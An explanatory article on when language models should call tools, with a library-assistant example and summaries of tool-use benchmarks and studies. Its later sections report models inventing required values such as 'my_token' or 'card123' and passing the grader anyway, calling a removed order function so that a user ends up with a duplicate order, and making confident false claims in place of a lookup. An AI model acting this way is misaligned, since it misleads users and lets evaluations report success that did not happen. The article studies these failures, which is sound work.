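# When a language model should call a tool in conversation, and what its calls do to the quality of its replies

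## Tool calls in a conversation and how fine-tuning shapes them

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, replies to a conversation by continuing its text one small piece at a time. On its own, a model can only write, so it can't check today's weather, read a company's database or send an email. Developers therefore connect it to tools, which are ordinary software such as a search engine, a database or a calculator. To use a tool, the model writes a structured request, known as a tool call. Outside software runs the request and adds the result to the conversation.

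A turn is one user message and everything the model does up to and including its reply. Not every message needs a tool, so in each turn the model either makes one or more tool calls or replies with what it already has.

Suppose a public library puts an assistant on its website and gives it one tool that returns the opening hours for a date and another that searches the catalogue by title or author. In one conversation, a visitor writes "When do you close today?", "What is the Dewey Decimal System?", "Is the book I wanted in?", "You said eight o'clock, right?" and finally "Can you extend my loan?" Only the first message should lead to a call.

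### The call loop

For "When do you close today?" the exchange between the library's software and the model goes like this.

1. The software sends the model one long text. It holds the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), a description of each tool, and the conversation up to the visitor's question. A description gives the tool's name, what it does, when to use it and which inputs it accepts.
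2. The model writes something. It can be a reply to the visitor, or it can be a call, which here means the name of the opening-hours tool and today's date.
3. If the text is a call, the software runs the lookup.
4. The software adds the result, "08:30 to 20:00", to the conversation as a new message and sends the whole text back to the model.
5. The model continues from this longer text. It may now write "We close at eight o'clock today", or it may write another call, in which case the software goes back to step 3.

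In a tool call, the model only writes text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, says that the model "never runs anything on its own". The tool descriptions are also text. OpenAI tells developers that it inserts them into the system message, in a syntax it trained the model on, and that they take up space in the context window and are billed like any other input.

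OpenAI (2025) published the format that its gpt-oss models, which anyone can download, use for tool calls. In the weather example OpenAI gives, the model first writes a short note to itself that it needs the weather function, then a message to that function containing the city, and then a special marker that means "run this". A finished reply ends with a different marker. Software detects these markers and either runs the tool or shows the reply to the user.

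Some tools, such as Anthropic's web search, run on the model company's own computers, where the developer doesn't see the loop of calls and results. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a question about a single fact typically takes one to three searches, while a comparison of several things can take ten or more. After each result the model decides again whether to call the tool, so one turn can contain a dozen such decisions.

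Nothing in the loop forces the model to write a call at step 2. It could instead confidently write "We close at six", because many libraries do. That would be a hallucination, though definitions of the word differ. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use it for plausible but incorrect statements, and they argue that models produce them because training and testing reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. *PhantomBench* (2026), a test of how models respond to concepts that do not exist, uses it for fluent content without factual support. If the library does close at six, the model's guess is a hallucination only under the second definition, because it is correct but unsupported.

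Opening hours are a bad thing for a model to guess. Models fabricate more often about things that are rare in their training data, which *PhantomBench* calls a well-established finding, and one library's Saturday hours are very rare. A model also has a knowledge cutoff, the date its training data end. Even if those data included the library's web page, the hours may have changed since.

### The other four messages

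The Dewey Decimal System is a scheme for shelving books by subject. Libraries have used it since the nineteenth century, and a model's training data will include many descriptions of it. A catalogue search would return books about the system, which is not what the visitor asked for. Under Anthropic's similar guidance on web search, Claude answers directly on established facts, mathematics and coding concepts, and searches for news, current prices and details of particular organisations that may have changed.

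According to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, the model calls a tool when the request matches the tool's description and the answer is not already in context. Suppose a user asks "You said eight o'clock, right?" after the model has looked up the opening hours. The question matches the opening-hours tool, but the result of the first call is still in the conversation, so by this rule the model would not call the tool again.

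"Is the book I wanted in?" matches the catalogue tool, but the visitor has not named the book. According to Anthropic, when a user asks "What's the weather?" without giving a location, its larger Opus models are much more likely to notice that the location is missing and ask for it, while its Sonnet models may guess a plausible city such as New York. In the library, a model that guessed the title in the same way would give an accurate answer about the wrong book.

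A model should sometimes try a tool before it asks the person for missing information. In *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, the developer Simon Willison (2026) compares two versions of the system prompt that Anthropic uses in its own chat product. He quotes a new passage that tells the model to do this when a tool could supply the information. Under this rule, if the library assistant had a third tool that listed the visitor's reservations, it should look there for the title first. With only opening hours and a catalogue, no tool can supply the title, so the assistant has to ask.

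The assistant cannot fulfil the last request because neither tool handles loans, so it should decline and point the visitor to the desk or the account page. It could just as easily generate a false reply like "Done, you have two more weeks", which would leave the visitor with a fine. Sometimes a model must make a call before it can decline. In the product whose prompt Willison examined, some tools are hidden until the model searches for them, and the model may say that it lacks an ability only after such a search finds nothing.

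### The choice to call is generated text

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Lambert's *Lecture 1*, from a course on training language models, explains that the model assigns a probability to each possible next token given the tokens so far, one of them is added to the text, and the process repeats. The model generates tool calls in the same way as prose. Saying that a model "decided" to call a tool means that it wrote the start of a call when it could have written the start of a reply.

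The Qwen3 models, which anyone can download, start a call to any tool with the same special token. *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (Chen, Siu and colleagues, 2026) uses the probability of that token at the start of the response to measure how inclined the model is to call a tool. This measure ranks questions well, but it misses some calls because they begin partway through a response.

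Models differ widely in how readily they call tools. Chen and colleagues gave five models a search engine, a calculator and a Python interpreter, with a neutral instruction that allowed tool use but did not require it. They asked each model 600 standalone questions that involved obscure facts, school arithmetic, or sorting words and dates. The call rate, the share of questions on which a model called a tool, ranged from 7% for the smallest Qwen3 model to 83% for a larger Qwen3 model. The tools, instruction and questions were the same for every model, so the gap comes from the models.

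The wording of a request can also affect whether a model calls a tool. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) built pairs of coding requests that differ in one verb. Qwen3-8B opened a tool call when asked to "write" a function and answered in prose when asked to "discuss" it. They kept only the pairs in which changing the verb changed the outcome, so the experiment shows that one word can change whether the model calls a tool, but not how often this happens.

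The developer's text also had a large effect. When Gong and colleagues removed the part of the prompt that shows the model how to format a call, the model almost stopped calling tools. When they kept that part but removed the rest of the developer's text, including the tool descriptions, the probability of a call was close to one whichever verb the user chose. A model can therefore lean heavily towards calling a tool before the user has asked for anything in particular.

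The choice of whether to call a tool shows up in the model's hidden state, the lists of numbers that each layer computes as the model reads and that it uses to calculate the probabilities of the next token. Gong and colleagues computed the average difference between the hidden states for "write"-type and "discuss"-type requests at one layer. Adding that difference to the hidden state produced a call on every "discuss" request in their test set, and subtracting it stopped the call on every "write" request.

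After these tests on single requests, the researchers tried the same intervention in the middle of multi-turn customer-service conversations from a benchmark called τ²-Bench, with 16 to 43 tools available and thousands of tokens of history. Adding the difference produced a call at 70% of the points where the model had been about to reply, while subtracting it stopped only 37% of calls. A random change of the same size did almost nothing, so the signal does affect tool calls in dialogue, but at that strength it no longer determines them alone. Other factors in long conversations also seem to lead a model to call tools.

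Developers can use plain instructions to make tool calls more or less likely. Anthropic suggests "Always call a tool first before responding" for those who want more calls, and a milder request to use judgement for those who want fewer. By default, an OpenAI model can make zero, one or several calls, but OpenAI also offers settings that require at least one call or prevent calls altogether. Neither setting suits the library, where one message in five needs a tool.

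### What training changes

A tool call is text that the model generates with some probability. Training, which happens in stages, can raise or lower that probability for some kinds of message and not for others.

The model is first pretrained to predict the next token across trillions of tokens from the web, books and computer code, which gives it most of its knowledge and its command of language. The result is a program that continues documents. Given the visitor's question about closing time, it might well continue with more questions, as on a library's help page.

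Fine-tuning is further training that shapes how the model responds. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example dialogues. It learns the format of tool calls, and which tool goes with which request, from the dialogues that contain them. Lambert notes in *Tool Use and Function Calling*, a chapter of his textbook on fine-tuning, that developers usually leave the tool's output out of what the model learns to reproduce. This matters for honesty because the model practises writing the request for the opening hours but not the hours that come back.

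Paying people to write fine-tuning examples is expensive, so developers mostly generate them by machine, or let a model add calls to its own training text, as the early system Toolformer did. The model tends to imitate whatever mixture of calls and plain replies the examples contain. For instance, a library assistant fine-tuned only on dialogues with a call in every turn has seen no examples of replying without searching the catalogue.

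Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of responses to the same message, one marked as better, and makes the better one more likely relative to the other. For the Dewey question, the pair might be a direct explanation, marked as better, and a response that searches the catalogue first. Lambert singles out this kind of training as a way to improve the choice between calling a tool and answering directly. This is plausible because the pair can isolate that choice.

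In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. When a task takes several tool calls, the score usually arrives only at the end, so the same score has to be used for every decision along the way.

A simple check can show whether a sum or a database entry is correct. To score the quality of a reply, developers can ask people, but they often use a language-model judge, a second model that compares the reply with written criteria and returns a score or a preference. Judges are cheap and fast, but they are known to favour longer answers and whichever answer they read first. Studies of tool use also rely on these judges, so a reported gain in quality is sometimes only a gain in a judge's scores.

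Each stage affects how readily a model calls tools, and a model can err by making a needless call or by missing a necessary one. Chen and colleagues point out that a needless call wastes time and money and, if the tool acts on the world, may do something irreversible, while a missing call can leave the model confidently wrong. They measured this on single questions, as most researchers in the field do. Such tests can't include a message that refers to an earlier turn, such as "You said eight o'clock, right?" These tests therefore leave open which turns in a real conversation need a call and how the model's mistakes affect its replies.

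## When a call is warranted: need, benefit and cost

Researchers can test whether a message warrants a tool call by having the model reply once without the tool and once with it, then scoring both replies. Wu and colleagues (2026) built a framework on this comparison in *To Call or Not to Call*. In their framework, each message x has a score without the tool, s₀(x), and a score with it, s₁(x), both between 0 and 1.

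Whether the model needs the tool for x depends only on s₀(x), the score of its reply without the tool. It needs the tool if s₀(x) falls below a threshold, which was 0.9 for replies scored on a scale. For questions with one right answer, the model needs the tool whenever its answer without the tool is wrong.

The benefit of a call is the difference b(x) = s₁(x) − s₀(x), which can be negative. If a developer can allow only K calls, the best plan is to rank the messages by benefit and call on the top K, skipping any whose benefit is zero or negative.

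Need limits the benefit of a call. No score can exceed 1, so b(x) is at most 1 − s₀(x). A reply that scores 0.9 without a call can gain at most 0.1 from one but can lose up to 0.9.

A low s₀ leaves room for improvement but doesn't guarantee it. In one test, Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, had to square very large numbers. It got all 1,000 problems wrong unaided, and all 1,000 wrong again when the researchers forced it to use a calculator. Google's Gemma 3 27B went from 1% right to 100% with the same calculator. The Llama model needed the calculator every time but never benefited from it because of how it used it.

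### Weighing the gain against the cost

When a model has to choose, neither reply exists yet, so there are no scores to compare. There is only some chance p₀ that a direct reply would be right and some chance p₁ that a reply after a call would be right. Count a right reply as worth 1 and a wrong one as worth 0, and let c be the cost of a call in the same units. A direct reply is then worth p₀ on average, and a call is worth p₁ − c. Calling is better when p₁ − c > p₀, which rearranges to

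p₁ − p₀ > c.

In words, call when the expected gain exceeds the cost.

Here is the rule applied to three questions for the library assistant, with invented chances. The chances for the Dewey question are based on the assumption that a page of catalogue results would slightly distract the model. When a visitor asks which novel comes first in a long detective series, the catalogue helps a little, since it lists the books but often gives the dates of reprints.

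| Question | Chance right without the tool | Chance right with it | Expected gain | Cost 0.15 | Cost 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When do you close today? | 0.05 | 0.95 | +0.90 | call | call |
| What is the Dewey Decimal System? | 0.97 | 0.93 | −0.04 | reply | reply |
| Which novel comes first in the series? | 0.60 | 0.70 | +0.10 | reply | call |

At a cost of 0.15, the rule gives an average value of 0.79 per question, compared with 0.71 for always calling and 0.54 for never calling. At a cost of 0.05, always calling does nearly as well as the rule (0.81 against 0.84), because the only wasted call is the one about Dewey, which would be a mistake even at zero cost.

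A cost of 0.15 means that the developer would accept 15 more wrong replies to save 100 calls. It has to cover fees, delay and the burden on the user, all of which are listed in *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026), a study of how models explore when information is incomplete. The value of a right reply also varies. If a mistake would leave the visitor with a fine, the developer might count a right reply as worth 3 instead of 1, and raising the chance of a right reply by 0.10 would then justify a cost of up to 0.30.

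Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the same reasoning to questions the model asks the user, where the benefit is weighed mainly against the user's effort. They criticise fixed confidence thresholds, which need tuning for each task, and methods that don't account for the stakes of each decision.

A limit on the number of calls works much like a cost. If a model can make only one call for the three library questions, it should use it for the closing time. If it can make more, it should use a second for the detective series and leave the third unused.

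**Over-calling** is making a call whose gain does not exceed its cost, and **under-calling** is replying without a call whose gain would have exceeded its cost. With the same model and the same question about the detective series, searching the catalogue is over-calling if the cost is 0.15, and not searching is under-calling if the cost is 0.05.

Other researchers define the mistake by need alone. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *SMART*, define tool overuse as relying on tools for tasks a model could solve from its own knowledge. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that an agent should call a tool only when it cannot complete the task reliably by reasoning over what it already has. Need is easier to judge in advance than benefit, because it doesn't depend on what the tool will return. But a need-only rule would allow all of the Llama model's useless calculator calls.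 It would also allow the detective-series search whatever resources it took, since a 60% chance of being right is hardly reliable.

### What seven models did

Wu and colleagues tested six open-weight models and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They ran each model with no tool, with a forced call on every item, and with a free choice of whether to call. The hindsight optimum is calculated afterwards by taking the better-scoring of the no-tool and forced-call replies for each item, so it includes a call only where the tool helped.

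The web search items came in three sets. The first asked for a paragraph about each of 500 people, places, products and other things named in real ChatGPT conversations. The second had 500 real user queries, half of which had triggered a search in the original product. The third had 314 short factual questions. The calculator items were word problems with very large numbers, chains of multiplications, and squares of large numbers. Every item was a single message, so none of these results come from multi-turn dialogue.

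The paragraphs and the replies to user queries were scored for factuality. One language model split each reply into claims, another checked every claim with its own web search, and the score was the share of claims that passed. A model judged answers to the short questions right or wrong against a reference answer, and arithmetic answers had to match exactly. The table gives the scores for two of the seven models, with call rates in brackets.

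| Task | Model | No tool | Always tool | Own choice | Hindsight optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph about a name | GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| | gpt-oss-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Real user queries | GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.87 (32%) | 0.94 (40%) |
| | gpt-oss-120B | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.57 (38%) | 0.66 (36%) |
| Short factual questions | GPT-5.5 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.66 (49%) | 0.76 (11%) |
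| | gpt-oss-120B | 0.38 | 0.76 | 0.76 (100%) | 0.79 (41%) |
| Word problems, large numbers | GPT-5.5 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.73 (29%) | 0.76 (4%) |
| | gpt-oss-120B | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.65 (31%) | 0.70 (4%) |
| Chains of multiplications | GPT-5.5 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 (66%) | 1.00 (1%) |
| | gpt-oss-120B | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 (61%) | 1.00 (10%) |

On the paragraphs, GPT-5.5 searched on 32% of items, close to the optimal 39%, but often on the wrong ones, and it scored exactly what it would have scored without searching at all. A model's call rate alone is therefore weak evidence of whether it chooses well. On the multiplications, its choices did not lower its accuracy, but it used the calculator on 66% of the problems when 1% would have been enough, which wasted time and fees.

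Other models searched for almost every name or none. Gemma 3 27B searched for 92% of the names and scored 0.80, the same as when it was forced to search every time. Mistral's 24B model never searched and scored 0.70, but would have scored 0.83 if it had always searched.

The table also shows how often a search repaired a wrong answer and how often it spoiled a right one. Answers to the short factual questions are either right or wrong, and the hindsight optimum is right whenever either reply is. Its lead over the no-tool score is therefore the share of all answers that a search repaired, and its lead over the always-tool score is the share that a search spoiled. For gpt-oss-120B, searching repaired 41 of the 62 wrong answers in every hundred questions, about two thirds, and spoiled 3 of the 38 right ones. For the other five downloadable models, searching repaired roughly 60% of wrong answers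 and spoiled between a tenth and a fifth of right ones.

GPT-5.5, by contrast, did worse overall when it was forced to search. Searching corrected 11 of its 35 wrong answers but turned 19 of its 65 right answers wrong. Part of the reason is that a model that knows more has fewer wrong answers for a search to correct and more right answers for it to spoil.

A reply spoiled by a search can still look reasonable. When gpt-oss-120B was asked what it knew about "Sky Blue", it described the colour without searching and scored 1. With a search, it received results about Coventry City, an English football club with that nickname, and about an American women's team. It wrote about football and scored 0.58. A judge also marked replies from 1 to 5 for completeness and relevance. Among gpt-oss-120B's replies that had full marks without a search, 11% lost marks for completeness when the model searched,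 and 8.5% lost marks for relevance.

Helpful and harmful calls were also nearly equal in number in a very different setting. *ToolGate* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that answers questions about images using tools for tasks such as reading text and detecting objects. The model gave its best answer just before and just after each of 15,782 calls. Of these calls, 11.8% turned a wrong answer into a right one, 9.9% turned a right answer into a wrong one, and the other 78.3% did not change the answer at that point.

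Budgets did not make the models choose better. When Wu and colleagues told the models the price of a search and how many calls they had left, most searched less as the price rose, but they still went over budget. The models' choices also matched the ranking by benefit poorly, and the match got worse as the number of permitted calls grew.

### What hindsight cannot tell a deployed system

Better decisions by GPT-5.5 would close only part of the gap between 0.85 and 0.94, because the optimum depends on the scores of both replies, which no deployed system has when it chooses.

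Liu and colleagues define the value of a call as its expected gain, p₁ − p₀, where p₁ is the chance of a correct final answer if the system makes the call and p₀ is the chance if it skips it. They point out that this gain can't be measured from logs of real use, because the system either made the call or skipped it in each logged conversation. They had to train their controller on a proxy, which was whether a call had turned a wrong answer right in an attempt that ended in success.

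Luck also widens the gap between the hindsight optimum and the best choice made in advance. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same question can get a right reply on one try and a wrong one on the next. For the detective series, the model is right 60% of the time without the catalogue and 70% with it, so if calls are free, the best choice in advance is to search, which gives 0.70. The hindsight optimum gets credit if either reply is right. If the two succeed or fail independently, that happens with probability 1 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.88, which no choice made before seeing the replies can reach.

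Over all three library questions, the best choices made in advance are right 87% of the time, and the best choices in hindsight are right 94%. A system that always made the best advance choice would therefore appear to fall seven points short when judged against hindsight.

Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, works this out for the similar problem of choosing which of several models should answer. If only each option's chance of success is known, the hindsight score can lie anywhere from the largest of these chances to their sum, capped at 1. For the detective series, the range is 0.70 to 1, and the exact figure depends on how often the two replies fail together.

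Measurements on that parallel problem suggest the effect is not small. With one pair of models, *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026) found that the hindsight score ranged from 95.2% to 98.0%, depending on which recorded reply to each problem the calculation used. *The Capability Frontier* (Fowler, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found that taking the best of several noisy averages, each based on ten or fewer replies, inflated accuracy by up to 8.7%.

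In the study of tool use, the downloadable models ran with randomness turned off. GPT-5.5 doesn't allow that, so some of its gap of 0.09 is probably chance. A second round of replies would help show how much. *Dynamic Routing as a New Dimension for Test-time Versatility of LLMs* (2026) makes this kind of check by counting an option as right for a question only if it succeeds in two independent attempts. The test is strict, since an option that works nine times in ten will still fail it fairly often.

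A deployed system can estimate the gain from a call using the information it has beforehand. Need is easier to estimate than benefit. For most of the downloadable models, Wu and colleagues could predict need more accurately from the hidden state than from the model's own statements, but their predictions of benefit were much less reliable. To predict benefit, a system also has to guess how good the tool's result will be and whether the model will make proper use of it.

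### Four awkward cases

Whether a question needs a tool depends on how the reply is measured, so anyone who claims it does should state the measure. Suppose a student asks the library assistant who devised the Dewey Decimal System and wants a source to cite in an essay. The model can correctly answer "Melvil Dewey" from memory. If the measure is correctness alone, the unaided reply scores 1, so the model doesn't need the catalogue and a call can't improve the score. If the measure also requires a real book that the student can find on the shelf, the unaided reply fails and the search is worth making.

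Changing facts can also distort the measured benefit of a call. The short questions in the study by Wu and colleagues include "Who is the current premier of China?" and "Who is the mayor of Paris?", each with a fixed reference answer. After the office changes hands, a model that repeats the old name from memory scores 1 and a model that searches and finds the new one scores 0, so the framework records a benefit of −1 for a call that was plainly right. Some of the questions on which GPT-5.5 scored worse after searching may be of this kind. The threshold rule still works when facts change, provided p₀ means the chance of being right today.

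If the assistant's unchecked "We close at six" happens to be right, a single trial would suggest that it didn't need a tool. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) therefore has the model answer each question ten times without tools, and counts the tool as needed if any answer is wrong. Few guesses will be right all ten times, but the test is strict even when the model knows the subject well. A model that is right 97% of the time, as in the Dewey example, gets all ten answers right only 74% of the time, so about a quarter of such questions would count as needing a tool.

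By this standard, Cheng and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B called a calculator needlessly on 38% of 4,000 arithmetic problems and failed to call it when needed on 3.5%. For Llama 3.2 3B, the figures were 15% and 39%. These figures measure whether calls matched need, but not whether they would have improved the answer. The same Llama model used a calculator badly in the other study, so some of the calls it missed may not have been worth making.

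In the last awkward case, a visitor asks the assistant to extend a loan, which neither of its tools can do. Here p₁ equals p₀ and the gain is zero, so under the rule the model correctly doesn't call. Whether the model "needs" a tool depends on how the scorer treats a refusal. The factuality measure that Wu and colleagues used gives 0 to any reply without a checkable claim. A bare "I can't do that" therefore scores 0 and counts as need, while "I can't extend loans, but the desk can" might get some credit for the claim about the desk. A made-up reply that included some true statements about the library would score higher than the bare refusal. A scale that measures only the truth of what the model asserts is thus a poor fit for questions that no tool can answer.

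### Why one score fits conversation poorly

The framework works best on arithmetic, where a reply is clearly right or wrong. The real user queries in the study include "should i get sugar free metamucil or the NOW psyllium husk" and a request for the top five games of a certain type. Factuality measures only part of the quality of replies to these queries, since they can be accurate without being useful, and their helpfulness is partly a matter of taste.

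Scoring replies by their share of true claims can even make a helpful call look harmful. If the model answers the question about fibre supplements from memory with three claims, all true, it scores 1. After a search it makes twelve claims, including prices and ingredients, and eleven are true. It now scores 0.92, so by this measure the call had a negative benefit, although the user has learned far more. Whether the user is better off depends on which claim was false and how much they rely on it, and the score reflects neither.

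A score for a single reply also misses what a call does for later turns. Looking up the closing time lets the library assistant answer "You said eight o'clock, right?" later, so one lookup improves two replies. Liu and colleagues faced the same problem within single tasks. Their proxy measure credits a call only if the answer improves immediately, and they acknowledge that it may undervalue calls that prove useful several steps later.

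## Calling, asking, declining or answering

Four of the five messages in the library conversation should get no call, but they don't all need the same kind of reply. A comparison of replies with and without tool calls misses these differences.

Researchers sort a model's turns by the action it takes. In the simplest scheme, the model calls a tool, asks the user a question, declines, or answers directly. Any of these can be right or wrong, depending on the user's message.

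| Message | Right move | A wrong move |
|---|---|---|
| When do you close today? | Call | Answer "We close at six" from memory |
| What is the Dewey Decimal System? | Answer | Search the catalogue |
| Is the book I wanted in? | Ask for the title | Search for a guessed title |
| You said eight o'clock, right? | Answer | Decline, claiming to have no access to opening hours |
| Can you extend my loan? | Decline | Ask for the card number |

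Asking for the card number sounds helpful, but no tool can use it, so the visitor types it in and gets a refusal anyway.

An assistant sometimes asks a question to get permission rather than information. If the library added a renewal tool, the assistant might ask "Shall I extend *Middlemarch* until 3 March?" before using it. Some researchers put such questions in a separate class, confirmation, because the model already has everything it needs for the call and is giving the user a chance to stop it.

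### A multiple-choice test

*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) presents a test built around the four classes. Its questions came from those people had contributed to the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public ranking of how well models use tools. A language model removed the questions that a model with broad knowledge could answer without tools, then turned each remaining question into up to three test items.

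One item keeps the original question, and the right move is to call a tool. Another leaves out a detail that the tool requires, as if "Is *Emma* in at the north branch?" became "Is the book in at the north branch?", and the right move is to ask for it. For the last, the language model wrote a new question on a related subject that the tools can't answer, such as a request for a student's grades when the only tool reads student records, and the right move is to decline.

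Each of the 3,652 items is a single message with four ready-made responses, one per class. Ross and colleagues computed the probability the tested model gave each response, adjusted it for length, and counted the most probable response as the model's choice. Every question needs live data, a database or special software, so a direct answer is always wrong and the test has no equivalent of the Dewey question.

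The models date from 2024. The downloadable ones chose correctly on 43% to 54% of items. Always picking the call would have scored 35%. Size didn't help much. The smallest Qwen 2.5 model scored 53.5% and the largest 49.2%. OpenAI's models had to write their own replies to a 300-item subset, and a judge model sorted those replies into the four classes. GPT-4-Turbo, which was also the judge, scored 64%, and GPT-4o scored 61%.

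The wrong choices differed by model family. The table gives the percentage of items on which each of three models chose each move, calculated from the counts that Ross and colleagues published. The xLAM family was trained specifically for tool use.

| Right move | Model | Called | Asked | Declined | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | Llama 3.1 70B | 95 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| | Qwen 2.5 72B | 34 | 64 | 0 | 1 |
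| | xLAM 7B | 31 | 60 | 3 | 6 |
| Decline | Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| | Qwen 2.5 72B | 37 | 46 | 4 | 13 |
| | xLAM 7B | 24 | 44 | 13 | 19 |

Llama called a tool almost regardless of the question. Qwen usually asked the user when a detail was missing, but it also asked on nearly half of the items where no detail could have helped. A benchmark that only checks whether the model avoided calling a tool would count those pointless questions as successes. xLAM 7B also made the opposite error, failing to call a tool on 42% of the items where a call was right.

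When an item came with no tools, Llama 3.1 8B still chose the tool call on 67% of such items and GPT-4o on 26%.

The researchers checked 50 of the questions meant to be unanswerable and found faults in nine, such as questions that a model could partly answer without a tool. Differences of a few points between models therefore mean little, but the gaps in the table are much larger. A small model fine-tuned on data built the same way reached 70%.

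### The turn the leaderboard skips

The Berkeley leaderboard also includes 800 multi-turn conversations in which a model operates simulated services such as a file system, a travel agency and a stock-trading account. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, call the leaderboard the de facto standard for evaluating tool calls and say it tests the ability to abstain, among other things.

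The 800 conversations are 200 scenarios in four versions. In the base and long-context versions, the user supplies everything the model needs, though most models score lower on the long-context one. In the missing-parameter version, one message leaves out a required detail, and in the missing-function version, one tool is unavailable for a turn. The user's messages follow a fixed script, and the next message supplies whatever was missing, whether or not the model asked for it.

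A program grades each conversation by comparing the state of the simulated services after each turn with the state that a reference list of calls produces. When a detail or tool is missing, the reference list contains no call, so the program has nothing to compare and skips the turn.

The leaderboard's maintainers skipped this turn deliberately. *Asking Earns Nothing* (Liu and Han, 2026) reports that they added a check of it in autumn 2024 and removed it eight days later. They chose to test whether the model performs correctly once it has the missing information.

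Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration is the Bottleneck*, measured what 26 models did in these conversations. They labelled each response as a call, a question, a refusal or a confirmation, using its format and key phrases. Each version has one right class, which they call the gold action: a call in the base and long-context versions, a question when a parameter is missing, and a refusal when a function is missing. Gold Action Recall, or GAR, is then

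GAR = conversations in which the model makes the gold move at least once ÷ all conversations in that version.

Accuracy is the share of conversations that pass the leaderboard's grader, and GAR is the share in which the model makes the gold move. When accuracy is higher than GAR, the grader must have passed some conversations in which the model never made that move.

For example, xLAM-2-8B asked a question in 39 of the 200 missing-parameter conversations but passed 131, so it passed at least 92 without asking one.

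| Model | Overall accuracy | Missing parameter: GAR | Missing parameter: accuracy | Missing function: GAR | Missing function: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xLAM-2-8B | 71.8 | 19.5 | 65.5 | 10.0 | 73.5 |
| xLAM-2-70B | 77.5 | 8.5 | 74.5 | 17.0 | 76.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.4 | 84.0 | 36.0 | 40.0 | 41.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 46.3 | 76.0 | 42.5 | 3.5 | 42.0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 69.4 | 85.5 | 62.5 | 37.0 | 69.5 |
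| GPT-5.4 | 51.6 | 44.0 | 41.5 | 65.5 | 52.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41.1 | 85.0 | 39.5 | 66.5 | 45.5 |

xLAM-2-70B had the highest overall accuracy of all 26 models and almost never asked for a missing detail. The general-purpose downloadable models (Qwen3, gpt-oss and GLM in the table) mostly did ask, and then often failed to complete the task. Without GAR, a model that asks and then bungles the task looks the same as one that never asks.

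The general-purpose models were much worse at refusing. In one scenario, a user said "fill up my car" without giving an amount, and Qwen3-8B correctly asked how many litres. Given a similar request with the refuelling function removed, it skipped the fuel without saying so and started the engine.

Part of the missing-function result may come from the scoring, however. Liu and Han report that the leaderboard's definition accepts any reply in words on the incomplete turn, including a clarifying question. GAR requires a refusal there, so a model that asks a clarifying question scores lower.

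GAR is also lenient because it counts a question asked in any turn. When Zhao and colleagues counted only questions asked in the turn with the missing detail, Qwen3-8B's figure fell from 84% to 66%, and xLAM-2-8B's from 19.5% to 15.5%.

A GAR above accuracy doesn't rule out grader errors either. GPT-5.4's GAR is above its accuracy in both versions, but Liu and Han found that in 16.4% of the incomplete conversations it passed, it had tried to make a change, such as placing an order, on the turn where it should have held back.

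### An invented value that passes

Zhao and colleagues describe a missing-parameter conversation that went as follows.

1. The user asks for something but leaves out a value that the tool requires. The model should ask for it.
2. The model calls the tool anyway and fills the gap with "my_token", a placeholder that nobody gave it.
3. The reference has no call for this turn, so the grader skips it.
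4. The next scripted message supplies the real value, although the model never asked.
5. The model finishes the task with the real value. The services end in the same state as in the reference, and the conversation passes.

In the missing-function version of the same conversation, the model invented the values "1234567890" and "card123" and passed again.

With a real person, step 4 would probably not happen. A library visitor who hasn't been asked for a card number has no reason to send one, so the renewal system would get only the number the model invented. The system would usually reject it, but it could belong to another reader.

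Models also call tools that they don't have. In a stock-trading conversation with the order function removed, xLAM-2-8B looked up the user's account and the price of Tesla shares, then called the absent function with correct arguments, and the simulation ran the call. When the function was restored on the next turn, the model ordered again, leaving the user with a duplicate order. In an audit of 78 conversations where a function was missing and this model didn't refuse, it called the absent function in 72.

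Other models try to work around the missing function. On incomplete turns in the missing-function version, Liu and Han found 343 attempts to change something, of which only five named the absent function and the rest used other tools. For instance, when the function for moving a file was missing, a model could copy the file and delete the original, which achieves what the user asked for.

### If the task gets done, does the route matter?

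That last workaround supports the view that only the outcome matters. The user wanted the file moved, it was moved, and stopping to ask would have taken more of their time. Zhao and colleagues accept that someone who cares about task completion can reasonably mark such conversations as passes.

Outcome grading also catches some bad guesses, such as the duplicate Tesla order, which left the account in the wrong state. Liu and Han studied seven models and found that, in 25% to 61% of each model's failed incomplete conversations, the model tried to change something on the turn where it should have held back.

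But how much a wrong guess costs depends on what the call does. Count the bother of answering one question as 1, let q be the chance that the model's guess is right, and let L be the cost of a wrong guess. Guessing is better than asking only if

(1 − q) × L < 1.

For a catalogue search with a guessed title, L might be 2, because the visitor reads an answer about the wrong book and has to write again. Guessing is then better than asking whenever the model is more than 50% sure. If the call orders a book from another library and charges the visitor's card, L might be 50, and the model should ask unless it is more than 98% sure. These figures are invented, but they show why a model can be sure enough to guess for a lookup and still need to ask before a payment.

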